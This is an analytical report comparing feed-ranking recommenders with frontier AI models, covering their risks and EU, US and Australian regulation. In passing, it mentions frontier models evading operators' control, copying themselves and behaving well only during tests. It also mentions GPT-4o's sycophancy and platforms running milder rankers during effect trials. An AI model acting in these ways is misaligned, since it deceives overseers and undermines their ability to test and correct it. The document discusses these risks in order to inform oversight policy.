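Some rankers now contain language models, which makes it harder to say how much compute they embody and whether they are still narrow. Meta's ad system uses versions of its language model LLaMA to turn the content of ads and posts into numbers that describe their meaning. Xiong and colleagues call such descriptions a prerequisite for scaling, but their results show a smaller gain from scaling even without them. Going from one layer to four reduced NE by 0.12% with the descriptions and by 0.07% without them.

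Kuaishou has gone further and uses models that reason about what a user might want. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a "fast-slow thinking" system for local services, in which a slow reasoning model suggests candidates directly and also improves a fast recommender that responds in real time. Using the slow model in both ways worked best. In *OneLatent* (2026), a user's recent activity triggers a large model to reason in the background and store its suggestions, so users don't have to wait for it. In a week-long test in September 2026, advertising spending rose 5.2% in one part of Kuaishou's local-services advertising, and the company has since rolled the system out to all production traffic.

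Suppose a ranker took 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs to train and relies on a language model that took 10<sup>24</sup>. Including the language model makes the total about a thousand times larger, although the ranker still only decides which existing items to show. Excluding it leaves out knowledge the ranker uses, such as the fact that two differently worded ads sell the same thing. Neither total is wrong, but they could put the same product on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

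The range of outputs a system can produce is a better guide to how narrow it is. A "generative" model supplies 57% of what Kuaishou's Brazilian app shows, but it generates the identifiers of videos that people have already uploaded. It therefore has no more actions to choose from than an ordinary ranker.

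## Whether narrow optimizers warrant the scrutiny given to general models

Governments have begun to demand safety tests and risk reports from developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models. A platform usually gets much less outside attention when it replaces a ranking system that serves a billion people. Whether this difference is reasonable depends on how much harm each kind of system could do and how anyone would detect it.

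### The case for comparable scrutiny

In a 2019 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon argued that making recommenders serve their users' values was one of the best causes a computer scientist could work on. They described the work on these systems as one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world. Thousands of engineers and a significant share of the world's computing power went into raising metrics such as clicks and time spent, which Vendrov and Nixon considered only weakly related to what users care about.

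Vendrov and Nixon estimated the stakes from the time people spend on platforms that use recommenders. People spent about a billion hours a day on Facebook in 2017, more than a billion on YouTube in 2019 and 140 million on Netflix. Their estimate used a total of 2.4 billion hours a day, which is 100 million years of human life every year. If better recommenders made that time 1% better, the gain would be a million quality-adjusted life years (years in full health) annually. The 1% is a guess, and they thought the result could easily be off by a factor of 100 in either direction.

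A loss like this would be hard to notice because it is spread across so many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed with a billion users raises the share who become depressed in a year from 5.0% to 5.1%. That is a million extra cases, but no doctor could attribute any one of them to the feed. A randomized trial with an 80% chance of detecting the increase would need about 750,000 people in each group. Netflix's holdback was large enough for that, but the browser-extension study of hostile posts on X, with 1,256 participants, would have had almost no chance of detecting it. By contrast, if someone used a frontier model to make a million people ill in one city, the harm would be obvious without a trial.

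Vendrov and Nixon mainly argued that aligning recommenders is good practice for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Intelligence agencies and websites trying to game the rankings constantly attack recommenders, which tests their robustness better than a company's own staff could. Recommenders also receive huge amounts of human feedback of uneven quality. And a recommender that helped people "become more physically fit" would have to learn a much more complicated goal than those in toy environments.

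Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1–10% of it for AGI. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that doubling the effort on AI safety would reduce the risk from AI by about 1%, so they put the indirect benefit at 0.01–0.1% of that risk. The charity put the whole risk at 3 billion quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year, which makes the indirect benefit 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year, about the same as the direct benefit. Vendrov had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

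The essay also lists ways the work could backfire. Success with recommenders might make people trust more capable systems to which the same methods don't apply. A control for reducing anger can also be used to increase it, and a system that suppressed anger might hide justified anger about a genocide. But Vendrov and Nixon took most seriously the objection that companies would eventually solve the problem anyway, because people would want the result.

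The argument from practice is weaker now than it was in 2019. Developers can study directly how simple feedback affects language models, as OpenAI did by accident with GPT-4o. Recommenders may still be better for studying slow effects, since many people have used the same feed for a decade.

Vendrov and Nixon originally described recommenders as extremely addictive and blamed them for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. In October 2021, after a reader objected, they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", but maintained that their main argument didn't strongly depend on that evidence. They are mostly right, because a feed can be better for people than no feed and still be 1% worse than it could be. But the concession matters for regulation, since lawmakers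 usually want evidence of harm before they restrict a product, and a missed improvement is a weaker reason to act.

### The case against

A ranker can do little except reorder existing posts, videos or ads. It can't break into a computer or explain how to make a pathogen. Much of the worry about frontier models comes from the range of things they can do, including things their developers didn't anticipate.

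A ranker that scores one post at a time can't plan ways to evade its operators' control. It can't copy itself to another server or behave well during a test just to pass it. Engineers routinely replace rankers and can restore an earlier version if a new one causes problems.

Many measured effects are small. Switching off Facebook's ranking for three months didn't detectably change political attitudes, and two months of work on Netflix's recommender raised the number of days on which members played something by 0.21%.

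A short list of actions doesn't rule out manipulation. In simulations, a recommender choosing among only three news sources learned to polarize its users. A narrow system's operators can also add to the risk. YouTube's outer loop now includes agents built on language models that can rewrite the reward the ranker learns from, so an inspector who examined only the ranker would miss the part of the system with the widest range of actions.

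The small effects come from comparing Netflix's recommender with a recent version of itself and from a Facebook trial that only switched ranking off. On X, switching ranking on shifted some political opinions, but switching it off did not shift them back. A ranker's effects can therefore be hard to undo even if the ranker is easy to replace.

The ranker may not be easy to replace either, if a business depends on it, as Netflix's billion-dollar estimate and Instagram's claim about lost engagement suggest. The company's executives, lawyers and lobbyists may resist switching it off, even though the ranker itself doesn't. Governments can also feel pressure. When Australia proposed to let people opt out of recommended posts, reporters asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether the lost profits would cause a rift with Donald Trump, according to Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark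 Bill to let social media users opt out*.

This is a good reason to regulate platforms, but it doesn't make a ranker similar to an AI that tries to avoid being shut down. Companies respond to fines, court orders and evidence about their own profits. eBay stopped buying search ads for its own name after an experiment showed that the ads achieved nothing. Nobody knows whether a general model that had learned to evade its operators would respond to anything comparable.

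### Severity, likelihood, reversibility and breadth

People on both sides of this argument tend to talk about how "dangerous" a system is, which mixes up several things.

| | Feed ranker | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the worst plausible outcome | Grave harm to some individuals, or a gradual change in a country's politics | Mass deaths, for instance from an engineered pathogen, or permanent loss of human control |
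| Likelihood | Some effect is certain, but its net harm is disputed | Estimates of a catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude |
| Reversibility | The ranking is easy to change, but habits, followed accounts and lost lives are not | Possibly none, and a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded |
| Breadth | Up to billions of people, mostly affected a little | Anything from one victim to everyone |

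Multiplying severity, breadth and likelihood can give similar expected losses for rankers and frontier models. Suppose rankers are certain to cause the loss of a million life years every year, and frontier models have a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 50 million people, who lose 40 years each. The expected loss from frontier models is then 2 million life years a year, only twice the loss from rankers. These numbers are invented, and putting the chance of disaster at one in 100 or one in a million would give a very different ratio.

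Narrow optimizers and general models differ more clearly in whether their harms can be reversed. If a ranker is slowly making people unhappy, a society can measure the damage this year, learn from the loss, and change the ranker next year. After a catastrophe caused by a general model, there may be no second attempt, so most of the useful work has to happen before release. Rankers need continuous measurement after deployment more than they need a test beforehand, because the harms that matter most would take months to appear in any test. Scrutiny of the two could therefore be comparable in cost and seriousness but use different checks.

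A few products are both narrow optimizers and general models. For example, a chatbot that a company trains to maximize the time people spend talking to it has the same kind of objective as a recommender, but can take as wide a range of actions as a general model.

### Europe's two thresholds

The European Union regulates the two kinds of system under separate laws. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs.

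| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What must be assessed | Risks from the service, including illegal content and effects on elections, fundamental rights, minors and mental health | Systemic risks from the model |
| When | Yearly, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks | From development onwards, while the model is on the market |
| Main tests | A yearly independent audit of compliance | Model evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
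| Other duties | At least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling; data for vetted researchers | Cybersecurity; reports of serious incidents |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms above the user threshold already face scrutiny similar to what the AI Act requires of frontier developers, with a higher maximum fine. They must consider how their recommenders contribute to each risk.

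The compute threshold applies only to models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. By the rough estimate given earlier, Meta's advertising model GEM could exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs several times over in a year, but it would not count because it is not general-purpose. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give models that play chess or predict the weather as examples of the same exclusion. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to classify the recommenders of the largest social media platforms as "high-risk" under the AI Act, which would have brought a different set of obligations. The final law left them out of that category and relies mainly on the Digital Services Act for AI built into very large platforms.

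Each threshold can only indicate which systems to examine, since neither compute nor a user count measures a system's effect. A large user base is hard to hide, but companies can dispute who counts as a user. The fashion retailer Zalando objected to its designation, arguing that only the part of its business that hosted outside sellers was a platform, and that only about 30 million of its 83 million monthly visitors bought from those sellers. The EU's General Court rejected the objection in 2025 because Zalando couldn't show which visitors had never seen the outside sellers' offers.

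Under the AI Act, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. The criteria for designation include the number of users, so reach already matters in the law on general models. One product may also meet both this compute threshold and the user threshold for the stricter rules of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well over twice the number at which those rules apply to a search engine.

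### What enforcement has looked like

The stricter rules of the Digital Services Act have applied to the first designated platforms since August 2023. An early case concerned TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos and let them exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. TikTok launched it in France and Spain in April 2024 without first assessing the risk of addiction, and the European Commission opened an investigation. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and agreed in August never to bring them back in the EU. The Commission didn't have to prove that anyone had become addicted, because skipping the assessment was itself a possible breach.

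In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. None of these violations concerned how X's ranking algorithm affects people, although researchers need that data to measure its effects.

A case against TikTok concerns the ranker more directly. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalized recommender. It suggested remedies such as effective screen-time breaks and changes to the recommender. TikTok can respond before any final decision. The European Parliament wants to go further and has called for a ban on the most harmful addictive practices and for risk-based safeguards for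 recommenders, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

The right to a feed without profiling has been less effective than it sounds. Analysts told Pearlman that platforms had worked around it, for example by making the option hard to find. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram easily choose a feed without profiling and keep it, because the apps had been switching them back to the profiled one.

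The AI Act has a much shorter record. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine their developers was scheduled to begin a year later. By December 2026, the Commission would have had that power for only four months, too little time to judge whether enforcement works. The rules have also been changing. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) covers the finalized Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. In its original proposal, the Commission asked to oversee AI systems built into very large platforms, which would put one institution in charge of applying both laws to them.

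### Testers and juries in the United States

American pre-release testing of frontier models began with voluntary agreements. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. That year the institute and its British counterpart tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 to see whether they could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development. These tests measure potential effect, meaning what a model could do if someone asked it to, so testers don't have to wait for an attack.

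The tests used on general models would be pointless for a ranker, which would fail every task. A comparable test would have to measure the platform's performative power, meaning its ability to change how its users behave. That would require real users, whom testers can't put through thousands of tasks overnight as they can a language model.

Much of the American scrutiny of social media feeds has happened in court. The main obstacle for plaintiffs is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Judges disagree about whether it also protects websites when their algorithms recommend those posts. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok for recommending videos of a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it, because the court considered the recommendations TikTok's own speech. In 2025 another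 appeals court held that Section 230 barred a suit that blamed Facebook's algorithm for radicalizing a mass murderer.

Other plaintiffs avoid the problem by suing over design features such as endless scrolling and notifications. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their apps heavily since childhood. The Australian Greens responded a day later with *US verdict shows urgent need for new Digital Duty of Care laws* (2026), which compared social media to cigarettes and slot machines and promised the party's own bill.

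The jury had to decide whether the apps' design was a substantial factor in harming one person, whereas the experiments measured average effects. An average effect near zero doesn't rule out such harm, since a feed might seriously harm one user in 1,000 and slightly cheer up the rest. But one plaintiff's history can't show how common such harm is, and a jury sees only the people who sued. Courts can therefore compensate people for severe harms that averages hide, but they are poorly placed to detect a small harm to everybody.

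### What Australia asked for and what it passed

On September 8, 2026, the Australian government published a draft Digital Duty of Care bill. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), which promoted the bill, social media platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. One option would include recommended posts, and the other would show only the friends and creators a person follows. The plan would neither ban algorithmic feeds nor switch users to chronological ones, although it is often described in those terms.

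The statement doesn't say that posts from followed accounts must appear in chronological order. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the plan as a move to chronological defaults, but the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that users would not have to opt in to the algorithm, according to The Nightly's *Social media laws*. According to Information Age's *'Digital duty of care' to let Aussies opt out* (2026), the government avoided calling the plan either "opt-in" or "opt-out" because users would see both options in a pop-up message. The main difference from Europe is that Australian platforms would have to keep prompting users, whereas nobody has to tell Europeans about the similar right they have had for years (The Next Web).

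The Department of Infrastructure's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) was vaguer than the announcement and never required a particular feed. It lets the minister order specified services to provide specified "user empowerment tools", and lists control over the kind of content recommended as an example. The choice of feeds would have come from a later order by the minister, who could have picked a different tool instead.

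Other parts of the draft are closer to the Digital Services Act. A service would have to assess its risks in writing at least once a year and before any change that could add new ones. It would also have to record how effective it expects each safety measure to be, and why. The penalty for breaching the duty was up to A$109.2 million. Features with "negative behavioural impacts" could not operate for social media users under 16, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers, although Australia had already banned under-16s from having accounts. Commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) criticized the draft's narrow view of harm, since it was unlikely to cover risks to elections or media freedom, which are central to the European law. The political shifts in the experiment on X would be such a risk.

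Parliament passed an amended version of the bill on November 25. The governing Labor party needed votes from the Greens, and their deal changed the bill considerably (The Queenslander, *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached*, 2026). The maximum fine rose to 5% of global revenue, which could be about $10 billion for Meta. People can sue platforms directly for harm, and platforms can be fined for failing to protect users from addictive algorithms. Labor had already dropped a power for the minister to classify new kinds of online harm. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the law also requires platforms to let users turn algorithms off, so this no longer depends on which tools the minister chooses. A week after the vote, *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) presented the new route to compensation as one of the law's main aims.

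"Turning the algorithm off" can mean several things. A platform could remove strangers' posts but rank the rest by predicted engagement. On X, the ranker promoted posts that clashed with users' values even among the accounts they followed, so removing strangers' posts would not necessarily remove this effect. A strictly chronological feed would remove it, but would favour accounts that post constantly. The European rule allows another version, in which everyone sees the same list of popular posts.

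It is also unclear how many people will choose the second feed. Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering, told Pearlman that years of default settings had made users passive. The social media specialist Ellese Ferdinands expected many to opt out and spend less time on the apps as a result. Experts quoted in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) complained that an all-or-nothing choice leaves little room for people who want some recommendations but not others. The industry group DIGI made a related point in the platforms' favour, telling Information Age that recommenders "don't just do one thing" and also help shoppers find small businesses.

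The prompts could at least produce good evidence without forcing anyone onto a feed they didn't want. A regulator could have platforms show the first prompt to a random half of users in January and to the rest in April, since comparing people who switch feeds with those who don't would be misleading. Suppose that by March 12% of the first half use the new feed, compared with 2% of the second half who found the setting themselves, and that average daily use is 58 minutes in the first half and 59 in the second. If the prompt affects people only by getting them to switch, those who switched because of it spend an average of 10 minutes less a day on the app (1 minute ÷ 0.10).

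### A trigger based on measured effects

If user counts and compute are both crude measures, regulators could try to measure effects directly. A law might apply stricter rules to any ranker that changes average daily use by more than two minutes compared with a stated default. This would exempt a clock app with a billion users but cover a smaller app that takes up most of its users' evenings.

A regulator can't use such a test to decide where to start, because nobody knows the effect until someone has run the experiment. The test makes more sense as a second step, where a service with enough users would have to run the experiment and the result would determine how much further scrutiny it gets. New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 takes a simpler approach. It restricts "addictive feeds" for people under 18, but defines them by their use of personal data to choose posts, without measuring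 whether anyone is addicted. This definition is much easier to enforce, but it treats all personalized feeds the same, regardless of how well they hold users' attention.

The platforms would probably have to run the experiments, since they control the feeds and have enough users to detect small effects. Drug trials work similarly: the manufacturer pays, but the regulator approves the plan, can inspect the records and sees the results even if they are bad. Some of the legal basis already exists. The Digital Services Act lets the authorities ask for data on how platforms test their recommenders, which could include old A/B tests. The Australian draft let the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, choose the metrics for risk assessments. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) covers data access schemes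 for researchers and "sock puppet identities", meaning fake accounts for investigating a service. Independent trials with browser extensions would be a useful check on the platforms' own figures, but they are too small to replace them.

Firms would have many ways to get a low number:

- **Choosing a strong default.** Netflix's recommender looks far more powerful next to random titles than next to its own recent version, and a firm that could choose the comparison would choose the second.
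- **Splitting up changes.** If the rule applied to each update separately, a firm could release twenty small ones that each stay below the limit.
- **Adding inactive users.** If ranking adds three minutes a day for 50 million people, including another 50 million who never open the app halves the average to 1.5 minutes. The total stays at 2.5 million hours a day, so the law should count that too.
- **Behaving differently during the trial.** Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly while they lasted. A platform could do much the same with a milder ranker, and Facebook's emergency changes in 2020 altered an experiment without any such intention.
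- **Running a trial that is too small.** Suppose the true effect is three minutes and the limit is two. With a standard error of two minutes, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 6.9, so a regulator who had to prove that the effect exceeds two minutes would fail. A firm would then have every reason to collect less data.

The law could easily solve the last problem by presuming that a ranker is above the limit until the whole confidence interval is below it. Uncertainty would then count against the firm, giving it a reason to pay for a larger trial. To address the other problems, the regulator would have to set the default and the outcome in advance, choose the trial dates without notice, and require a permanent holdback so that the cumulative effect of small changes is recorded. Even then, the trial would mostly fail to measure how creators respond to the ranking.

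Choosing what to measure is harder. Viewing time is easy to log, but it doesn't measure harm, and a platform might reduce its effect on viewing time by making a useful service worse. Depression or hostility would be better outcomes to measure, but they require surveys, and the depression example needed about 1.5 million respondents. A trigger based on viewing time is feasible now for the largest platforms. One based on well-being could catch only large effects, so it might miss a feed that does a small amount of harm to a very large number of people.
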